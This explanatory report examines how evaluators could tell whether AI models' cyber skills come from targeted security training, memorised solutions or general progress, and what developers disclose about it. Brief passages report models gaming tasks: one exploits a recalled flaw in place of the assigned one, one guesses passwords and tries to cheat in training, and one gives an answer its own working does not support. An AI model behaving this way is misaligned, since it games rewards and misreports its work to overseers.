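METR encountered this problem in AI research, rather than security, when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. One of its tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on this test than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR called it plausible that training was "specifically optimized for tasks similar to Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", in findings that Anthropic published in the September 2026 system card.

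The model's other results fit that suspicion. It was still below expert level on Sunlight, which requires open-ended research and a written report, and on a test of conceptual argument. But METR also noted that leading models are especially strong when a task has a clear score and gives plenty of feedback. A model trained on many kinds of measurable task could therefore excel at the speedrun without having practised anything like it.

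METR had far more information than most outsiders. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR also used a source it couldn't disclose. Even so, it went no further than "plausible" on where the model's abilities came from, though it was assessing the abilities themselves and may not have pursued their origin as far as it could.

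### New and private tests

It is hard to notice during training that a model is recalling published solutions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that the scores of a contaminated model (one trained on the test tasks) rise just as they would if it had really improved. Detecting the problem requires a test from outside the training process, such as a withheld version of the original or new tasks written after the developer collected its data.

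Wang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing four models' results on flaws made public before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The test could have missed a real difference, because there were few recent flaws. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 8 percentage points, so memory might have contributed nothing or a large part of its score.

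OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from recent flaws for GPT-6 Astra because of the same worry. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in the original test where Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it. The security company Penligent lists the scores on both versions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same scores for the original.

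| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, older flaws | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 points |
| OpenAI's version, flaws from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% | 27.5 points |

Both models did much worse on the new flaws, either because they had memorized some of the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Astra's lead over Sol grew slightly, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come from memorization. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra couldn't score above 100% on the old test.

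Astra's lead could still come from targeted training, because the new flaws are in the same JavaScript engine as the old ones. A model trained on hundreds of older flaws in that engine would have learned the engine's memory layout and defences, which would give it an advantage on new flaws.

Private tests leave the same question open. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, which "was solved the first time we used it", as The Jakarta Post quotes the institute. No model could have practised on the range itself, but it is built from Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used system for managing accounts and permissions, and a developer could easily build practice networks from the same software. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products with no planted flaws. Astra's success rate on its medium challenges was 30%, compared with 15% for Sol, and practice on similar products could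 have helped there too.

### What finding an unknown flaw rules out

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search for flaws that nobody had reported. They argue that a test based on known flaws can't always distinguish new skill from a remembered solution. An unreported flaw can't have been identified as a flaw in the training data, so a model's discovery of one "must be genuine."

This is a sound argument against recall, with small exceptions. The model's training data might include a nearly identical flaw in another program that copied the same code, or a complaint about a crash that nobody recognised as a security problem.

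Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, doesn't show where the model's skill came from, and Carlini and colleagues don't use it as evidence of that. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was valid but didn't check the start. This was normally harmless, but Mythos Preview found that a single report could delete the only entry in a list and then make the system add a new entry after the deleted one, writing to an address that no longer existed.

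That code ran only if the start of the range was both below one number and above another, which is impossible without an overflow. OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them, and a start about two billion away from the real range made the subtraction overflow. Both comparisons then came out true, and the system crashed.

Nobody had published the OpenBSD flaw, so the model couldn't have remembered it. But the flaw combines familiar kinds of mistakes: a missing range check, a write through a null pointer and an integer overflow. A developer could produce thousands of practice tasks with the same mistakes, much as Lbath and colleagues did by removing checks from working programs. Training on those tasks would better prepare a model to find the flaw, but so would spending the same time debugging ordinary network code.

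The argument also reveals little about how unusual the skill is. GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, was given no descriptions of the 142 flaws that became public after its cutoff, and it still reproduced 5 of them. Effort matters here as much as it does on CyberGym. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

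### Giving every model the same practice

If one model leads because it has practised a kind of task, giving both models that practice should shrink the lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 56 models. With the same pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on the general knowledge test MMLU and 19 points higher on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference on each test fell to about half a point.

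The researchers also checked the method on models whose training they controlled. They fine-tuned some older models on the relevant examples, which gave those models a lead much like that of the newer ones. The lead disappeared when they gave all the models further training of the same kind.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to do this with almost no training data. The method first trains a model on a single question with a known answer. The model then answers each test question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer. Specially trained versions of one mathematics model had outscored the original by 27 points on average. Most of that lead disappeared after this training, which suggests that the original already had much of the skill in latent form.

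An evaluator could give Opus 5 and Mythos 5 the same short training in exploit-writing, using a program to check whether each exploit runs. Rewarding the most common answer wouldn't work, because a flaw can have many different exploits. If Opus 5 quickly caught up, its main disadvantage would have been a lack of practice, as we would expect if only Mythos 5 had security training. If it stayed behind, model size would be a more likely explanation for the gap.

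Neither result would be conclusive. One model that Wang and Heckel tested kept its lead after the treatment, even though that lead came from extra training on the outputs of a much stronger model. A lead that survives therefore doesn't rule out targeted training. The choice of practice material can also change the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different datasets, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

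It can also be hard to tell whether the practice revealed a skill or taught it. A few dozen examples are unlikely to teach a model how to exploit a browser from nothing, but several thousand might. Evaluators would therefore need to record how quickly each model improves as well as its final performance. They would also need the model's weights or a fine-tuning service that accepts this kind of training data, which for leading closed models requires the developer's cooperation. The resulting model would be better at attacks, so someone would have to keep it secure.

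### What partial access adds

#### Saved copies from during training

An evaluator with several checkpoints of one model can see when its cyber skill appeared. A sharp rise between two checkpoints while coding skill stayed flat would suggest that something specific in the training between them caused it.

AISI saw part of such a record for Mythos Preview. The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners received the later one. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the released version also scored well ahead of the early one on Epoch AI's wider set of tests, so the improvement is probably real. AISI had no list of what Anthropic trained in between,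 so the date of the improvement explains little about its cause.

A jump in a model's score can also reflect the test's format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through training and found that it could complete factual statements after 70,000 steps, but couldn't answer multiple-choice questions until 99,000 or negated versions of those questions until 868,000. If a security test uses a format that the model learns late, its score could jump when it learns the format, long after it learned the security material.

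Light fine-tuning can also help show where a skill came from. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes checkpoints that still fail a test to predict when the skill will appear without fine-tuning. If an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had matched the later one after light fine-tuning, the early checkpoint would already have had most of the skill.

A developer can easily share checkpoints with a trusted tester, because it has already made them. Checkpoints are least useful when the developer mixes all kinds of training together throughout the run. For example, security made up about 4% of every step of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, so every interval between checkpoints contains security, coding and office work in the same proportions.

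#### Training without the security material

An ablation would show more directly where a model's hacking skill came from, but outsiders must rely on the developer to run it. Removing security text from pretraining would also require retraining the model from scratch.

Someone also has to decide what counts as security material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that could help. It selects pretraining documents that resemble the questions in a test. Comparing every document with every question would take too much computation, so the method trains a simple classifier to recognise the most similar tenth and keeps those. A developer could instead use the same kind of classifier to find security documents and remove them. The developer could also use it to add security documents, which would be targeted training even if the model never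 practised a security task.

Chance differences between training runs can hide a small effect. Suppose cyber scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one normal run and one ablated run has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and three runs of each would only reduce it to about 2.4. Developers can afford to repeat runs with small models, but a small model may not respond to security training as a large one does.

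#### Tracing results back to training data

An evaluator who has the training data can at least search it for test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can find leaked or paraphrased test questions, but a training set could pass it and still contain a lot of security practice.

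Influence methods try to measure which training examples shaped a particular output. In one simple version, the influence of an example is the sum, over saved checkpoints, of

learning rate × (g_example · g_output).

Here g_example is the direction in which the training example pushes the model's parameters, and g_output is the direction that would make the output more likely. If the two point the same way, the example probably helped produce the output.

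For an exploit, the evaluator would want to know whether the most influential training examples came from security tasks or ordinary debugging. Calculating influence requires the model's weights, several checkpoints and a pass through every candidate example. In reinforcement learning, those examples are the model's own attempts, so the developer must have saved them along with their rewards. The influence may also be spread over millions of examples, with none standing out.

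Influence scores also cannot establish what the developer intended. If the most influential examples were debugging tasks, the developer might have included them to teach programming or because they help with exploits. The scores would be the same in both cases, but only including them to help with exploits would be targeted training.

Odd behaviour can sometimes be traced to its source more simply. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, reports that some computer-use training environments had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that the habit then spread to other situations. Anthropic examined every environment in that group and found that around half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Nobody had noticed the openings because earlier models were too weak to find them.

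An outsider who saw the model guessing passwords could have suspected security training, but the cause was a fault in tasks meant to teach something else. Even a full list of the training environments wouldn't have shown how much the model learned from them. According to the same review, Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat in roughly a fifth of its training attempts but earned a reward for cheating in only 0.06%.

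## What developers disclose about security training, and what evaluators would need

Most of what outsiders know about a model's security training comes from a sentence or two in a launch post or system card. Developers word these sentences differently, in ways that matter to anyone trying to explain a model's scores. The table compares five recent statements with the five possible sources of skill: general progress, targeted security training, incidental practice, remembered solutions and latent skill.

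| Wording | Developer, model and date | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyber capabilities | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Training meant to produce those capabilities, chiefly exploit-writing | Defensive training and the other four sources |
| not "optimized for cyber capabilities" | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Making security a main goal of training | A smaller amount of any security training, and the other four sources |
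| "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Security tasks that Anthropic knowingly included | Tasks that slipped in, and the other four sources |
| "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 launch post, July 2026 | The same tasks, as a matter of policy | The other four sources |
| "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Nothing | The amount and kind of security training, and the other four sources |

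The Sonnet 5 wording is the weakest of the four denials, because developers optimise a model for many things and could train it on thousands of security tasks without it being "optimized" for security. For example, about 4% of MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning was targeted security practice, but Xiaomi could fairly have described the model as not optimised for security.

Anthropic added that any security skill in Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities" rather than from targeted training. "Likely" is reasonable in a claim about causes, because causes are hard to measure. But Anthropic can check whether the training included security tasks, and if it included none, Anthropic could have ruled out targeted training without hedging. It may have hedged because some tasks are hard to classify, or just out of habit.

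Anthropic also described Opus 5 as "not optimized" for cyber capability, then made the stronger claim that it had not deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. "Not optimized" can therefore describe a model with no deliberate security training. In its summary of the Sonnet 5 card, however, Anthropic used only that weaker phrase.

If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities, as OpenAI says, then GPT-5.2-Codex had no such training. OpenAI had not made this clear in GPT-5.2-Codex's launch post. The older model may still have been trained on capture-the-flag exercises.

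News reports often change the scope of these statements. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* states that the model's capabilities "are not the result of targeted training", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's "not explicitly". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* went further still and ruled out training on any security-related tasks. SecurityWeek instead narrowed Anthropic's statement about Opus 5, reporting that the company had avoided training the model directly on "offensive cyber tasks" when Anthropic had written "cyber tasks". SecurityWeek's version leaves open the possibility of defensive training, which Anthropic's wording appears to exclude.

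### The standard paragraph on training data

A system card also has a general description of the training data, where details about security training would naturally go. Anthropic used nearly the same paragraph for Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. Like the description in the Mythos Preview card, that paragraph lists only broad categories of data, and much of the rest explains how Anthropic's web crawler treats websites.

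These three models differ greatly in hacking skill, and Anthropic avoided cyber training for at least one of them. An evaluator can't distinguish a model trained on no security tasks from one trained on a million using a paragraph that would read the same for both.

The paragraph was slightly more informative in the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. There, Anthropic also listed data from labelling services and paid contractors, from users who had agreed to share it, and from its own internal work. Anthropic also named two of its training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. In the 2026 versions, it mentions only "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning".

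A useful description of a training task can be very short. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took two sentences to describe the environment, behaviour and reward it used to teach the model not to destroy a user's work. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's own, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI also built a new test to check that the training had worked. It published nothing comparable about how it trained the same model to find vulnerabilities.

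### A correction that changed how to read a score

One disclosure in the Opus 4.5 card was precise enough to change the meaning of the model's ARC-AGI-1 result. In this test, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. The test's makers publish some of the puzzles and hold others back. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. On 24 November 2025, it corrected the card to say that it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and public test puzzles.

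Anthropic also replaced a graph in the card. The original showed scores on the public test puzzles, and the new one shows scores on a "semi-private" set that Anthropic had not trained on. Readers of the first version would have taken the graph as evidence of how well Opus 4.5 handled new puzzles. The correction made clear that the model might have practised on some of the public ones.

The 80.0% score on the semi-private set doesn't have that problem. But the model had practised on puzzles of the same form, so the score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of test. Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.5 specifically for ARC-AGI-2, the test's successor, on which the model scored 37.6%, compared with 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practice on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can't explain that gain, although practice on the older puzzles may have helped.

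The same card has no equivalent for security. Its passage on CyberGym gives the test settings and a score of 50.6%, averaged over five runs of 1,505 tasks. It doesn't disclose whether the model was trained on bugs from OSS-Fuzz, the source of the CyberGym tasks. Anthropic could have added one sentence naming any collections of bugs used in training and stating whether it had removed the ones in the test.

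### What the law requires

As of December 2026, five sets of rules in the European Union and California are relevant, and they differ in who can see the information.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it covers about training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation, for which the code of practice provides a form | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training stages, main design choices, what the developer optimised the model for, and the type, origin and selection of data |
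| Safety and security chapter of the EU code | The AI Office | How the developer built the model, and how its training method and data differ from those of its other models |
| EU summary of training content | The public | Kinds of data and main sources, including synthetic data |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with some reports going to the state's emergency services office | No specific duty; it covers risk assessments, safeguards and incidents |
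| California's AB 2013 | The public | A high-level summary of datasets, including their sources, purpose and approximate size |

None of these rules requires a developer to list its security environments or define its rewards.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The code's documentation form has a section on what the developer designed the model to optimise for. This section could cover the rewards used in training, but developers need only give a general description of a few hundred words and could probably do so without mentioning security.

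The code's safety and security chapter comes closest to what an evaluator would want. It applies to the most capable models and lists cyber offence among four risks that developers must always assess. A developer that adds security training to a new model should arguably report that training as a difference from its other models. But a high-level description is enough, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than to outside evaluators. Developers publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

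The EU's public summary of training content covers every stage of training, but it is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with an interest in the data. Developers list large public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and describe private data in general terms. They also have to identify models that generated synthetic data. This information could help show whether a stronger hacking model generated some of a weaker model's training data, but not whether that data concerned security.

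AB 2013 is similar. Developers have to explain how their datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and "writing and reviewing code" would be a truthful answer for a model trained on security tasks. The law also exempts systems whose only purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, so it might not cover a specialised model for cyber defenders.

SB 53 also prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer presents the absence of security training as a safeguard, falsely claiming that absence might be illegal, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. A narrow but accurate phrase such as "not optimized" would be hard to prove false. Anthropic lists both SB 53 (under its full title, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act)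 and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

### What evaluators would need

The list below isn't an existing standard. It comes from the problems that evaluators face in the cases described so far.

| Field | What the developer would report | What an evaluator could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Security data | Its amount and share at each training stage | Whether there was enough targeted training to matter |
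| Environments by type | Tasks for finding, triggering, patching and exploiting flaws, attacking networks and writing secure code | Which scores practice could have raised directly |
| Reward definitions | What earned a reward, and any loopholes found | Where the practice stopped, and how much of it was incidental |
| Overlap with tests | Shared flaws, programs and task formats | How much of a score could come from memory or familiarity |
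| Security data from other models | Which models wrote it, and their own security training | Whether the skill came second-hand |
| Filtering and reduction | What the developer removed or suppressed, and how | Whether a low score means missing skill or latent skill |
| Checkpoint scores | Cyber and coding scores during training, with equal budgets | When the skill appeared, and whether coding rose with it |
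| Ablations | Scores with and without the security material | The effect of the security training itself |

Some of these fields have precedents. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with answers to standard questions, including why it was created. A dataset's purpose matters here because it separates targeted training from incidental practice. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the short documents that grew into today's system cards. They wanted these documents to include details of the training data but accepted that companies might not be able to provide them.

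More recent efforts focus on tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether each company tested a version of its model without safety training and whether it mentions fine-tuning the model for the task. In one entry, the company tested a version without safety training but didn't mention fine-tuning it for the task. These records help an evaluator judge whether a test brought out a model's full skill, but they don't cover what the developer trained into the model it sells.

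Several of the fields need careful definitions. Take the share of security data. A security task often takes many more steps than an ordinary question, so its share depends on what the developer counts. Suppose 4% of attempts are security tasks, and each uses five times as many tokens as the average for other tasks. Security then accounts for

(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

of the tokens. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wanted its security training to look small would give only the first.

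Developers should also name the tasks a model trained on instead of calling them defensive or offensive, since researchers disagree about which label fits triggering a crash. An evaluator who knows that a model practised triggering crashes can interpret its scores without settling that disagreement.

Overlap between training data and tests is harder to check in security than in most subjects. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer material, it compared sequences of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of them with a test. It also filtered out documents with "canary strings", unusual markers that test makers add to their material so that developers can recognise it.

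Anthropic still found reworded questions and solutions from a mathematics competition in Opus 4.5's training data. On one problem from that competition, the model's working led to the fraction 27,903/32,768. The problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which did not follow from its working.

Text matching would probably work even less well for a test like CyberGym, because most of the text in each task is the source code of a public program, which nearly every coding model has seen. To check whether a model had practised on the flaw in a task, developers would need to compare bug identifiers and patches instead.

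Checkpoint scores would probably be the easiest for companies to add, because they already have some of them. Anthropic tested several saved copies of Opus 4.5 during training and found that some did better on cyber tests while others did better in biology or autonomous work. It then took the highest score any copy achieved. Using the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating danger, but it leaves out the pattern of scores across copies, which would help evaluators work out where a skill came from. A list of the scores in order, with a note on what changed between copies, would be more useful for that.

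Evaluators also need this information promptly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not yet published a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber when it announced the model in August 2026. By the time a card appears, journalists and other developers may already have settled on an explanation for the model's scores.

### Applying the list to Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's statement that it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks is one of the clearest any developer has made, but it covers only part of the list.

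Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to covering the first two fields. If a "cyber task" includes all work involving security flaws, the number of security environments should be zero. But Anthropic doesn't define the term, so an evaluator can't tell whether the company also removed ordinary repair tasks that happen to fix vulnerabilities.

Anthropic gives no details about what it rewarded Opus 5 for during training. Knowing how many training environments rewarded unauthorised access would help evaluators judge whether incidental practice explains why an intermediate copy of the model guessed common passwords.

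Anthropic mentions one precaution against overlap between Opus 5's training data and its cyber tests, which is that CyScenarioBench is private. Other tests use public flaws in Firefox and in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic doesn't report checking whether the training data included published exploits for them.

Anthropic doesn't name the models that generated some of the training data or say what that data is about. It lists "classification" as one of its filtering methods but doesn't say whether the filter removed security material. It also doesn't say whether the effort to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7 carried over to Opus 5, which affects any comparison with Opus 4.8.

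Anthropic's policy is to test several saved copies of a model during training, so it probably has some cyber scores for earlier copies of Opus 5. Unless the card states otherwise, Anthropic's own cyber results in it are for the final version only. The card includes no ablation.

A much better statement could be as short as this example, which uses invented figures: "None of the 20,000 training environments asked the model to find, trigger or exploit a security flaw. About 300 ordinary repair tasks happened to involve one, and 150 others had openings that rewarded unauthorised access. Mythos models wrote 10% of the fine-tuning data, after a filter had removed security topics. Anthropic did not use the methods that had reduced cyber skill in Opus 4.7."

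From such a statement, an evaluator would know that about 2% of the environments involved security. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would then look mostly like general progress, though some skill might have come from the Mythos data despite the filter, and some might have returned when the reduction ended. Checkpoint scores or an ablation could show how much each contributed.

### Trade secrets and help to imitators

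Developers have good commercial reasons not to disclose their security training. Training environments take effort to build, and Millidge thought that security environments were among the main things Anthropic's rivals lacked. A detailed list of environments would show rivals what to build. Even the share of training tasks that involve security could reveal how much practice is enough.

Developers would give less away if they disclosed broad ranges instead of exact shares. AB 2013 already allows ranges for the size of a dataset, and "less than 1%" or "1% to 5%" would be precise enough for most attempts to work out where a model's hacking skill came from. Xiaomi published more exact shares for MiMo-V2.6, but it also released training tasks and presumably had less to lose by being open. A company that sells access to a closed model may reasonably not want to publish that much detail.

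The risk of helping attackers is more serious. If a published ablation showed that 1,000 exploit-writing tasks had doubled a model's success at exploitation, the result would be very useful to evaluators, but also to anyone who wanted to train an open-weight model to attack systems. Publishing the details of rewards for exploit-writing carries the same risk. Stating that a model was not trained on such tasks gives an imitator almost no help.

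A developer could reasonably publish the types of training environment it used and their approximate shares, any known overlap with tests, and any attempt to reduce the model's hacking skill. It could share exact rewards and ablation results only with a government institute or another trusted reviewer.

Developers already use tiers like these. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the danger that Mythos Preview might act against people's wishes. The public version leaves out text that could aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but Anthropic's technical staff can read the full version. The company also planned to show the removed text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were justified.

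Some of those cuts cover information an evaluator would want. Notes in the public version mark text removed to protect intellectual property in both the passage comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models and the passage on training environments. External reviewers may therefore already have relevant information, although their task was to assess a different risk. Similarly, OpenAI's account of its safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex card is a public summary of a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

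When reviewers have confidential access, everyone else gets their conclusion without the evidence. METR had such access to Mythos 5.1 but concluded only that it was "plausible" that training had targeted one of its tests. Reviewers could be more useful if they publicly answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the model practise writing exploits?" and "Did security tasks make up more than 1% of attempts?" The answers would reveal very little about how to build the tasks.

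### The cost of finding out

The fields vary widely in how much work they take. A developer can count and label its environments using records it should already have, and a language model could do much of the sorting. But no one could reasonably expect a developer to repeat pretraining without security text for every release.

Repeating only the end of training is much cheaper. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 30% of a model's total computing power and all the security tasks come in its last tenth. Repeating that part without them would take

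0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

of the original computing power. Because training runs vary by chance, an evaluator might want three runs with the security tasks and three without. One run already exists, so the developer would need five more, at a total of 15%. That is still a lot of money for a leading model.

The saving also disappears if security tasks run throughout training, as they did for MiMo-V2.6. A reasonable compromise would be to require the fields that are easy to report for every major model, and an ablation only when a developer relies on the absence of security training as a safeguard or when a model's cyber skill jumps well ahead of its coding skill.

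### The incentive to deny

Disclosure could also make developers' statements less reliable. If regulators come to treat security training as a warning sign, developers will have a reason to call it something else. They could describe training on finding memory errors as "software reliability" and training on attacking networks as "system administration". They might also avoid looking closely at ordinary coding tasks, because they wouldn't have to report loopholes they hadn't found.

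Bayes' rule shows how much a denial is worth. It multiplies the odds that a model had no security training by

P(denial | no security training) / P(denial | security training).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer that did no security training would deny doing any 90% of the time, and one that did some would still issue a denial, perhaps a narrowly worded one, 30% of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds that the developer did none by 3, so an evaluator who started at 50% should move to 75%. If outside checks cut the 30% to 5%, the same denial would multiply the odds by 18 and move the evaluator to about 95%. Developers are about equally likely to publish the standard paragraph on training data whether or not they did security training, so reading it should not change the evaluator's estimate.

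Developers sometimes have an incentive to advertise security training rather than deny it. OpenAI announced its vulnerability training in the launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex, alongside new programmes for defenders, and it markets its specialised cyber models partly by citing their training. A company that wants security professionals as customers may exaggerate how much such training achieved. Definitions based on the content of tasks would help against both denial and exaggeration, because they leave developers less room to choose a convenient label.

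### Checking the training logs

The strongest protection against a false or careless statement is to let someone compare it with the record of training. During reinforcement learning, the developer can save each task the model attempted, what the model did and what reward it earned. A reviewer with access to this log doesn't have to read much of it. If security tasks make up a share *q* of all attempts, the chance that a random sample of *n* attempts contains at least one is

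1 − (1 − q)^n.

If security tasks made up 4% of attempts, as in MiMo-V2.6, a random sample of 75 attempts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If they made up 0.1%, the reviewer would need to sample about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the log, so 3,000 would work just as well for the more than 100 million attempts in Reflection's training run for Beam.

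Anthropic already does much of the necessary work for other reasons. Before training Mythos Preview, it checked its environments for loopholes and for tasks whose instructions didn't match their rewards. It separately scored environments on whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and had people review those with the highest scores. It also monitored the model's attempts during training. Anthropic could use the same system to identify tasks that reward finding or exploiting flaws.

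Anthropic's checks found many problems, which it fixed before training, but it knows they missed some and has not measured how many they catch. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected the report to clarify that staff had tested one key component of the training monitor for weaknesses rather than the whole system. A reviewer who signs off on a training log should likewise state exactly which parts they checked.

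A random sample of the training log is only useful if the log is complete. If a developer left out a block of training, by accident or on purpose, the reviewer would never see it. Comparing the log with records of computing use would make a large omission harder to hide. The reviewer would also need to check separately the pretraining data, where ordinary documents can contain security material, and any fine-tuning examples written by another model.
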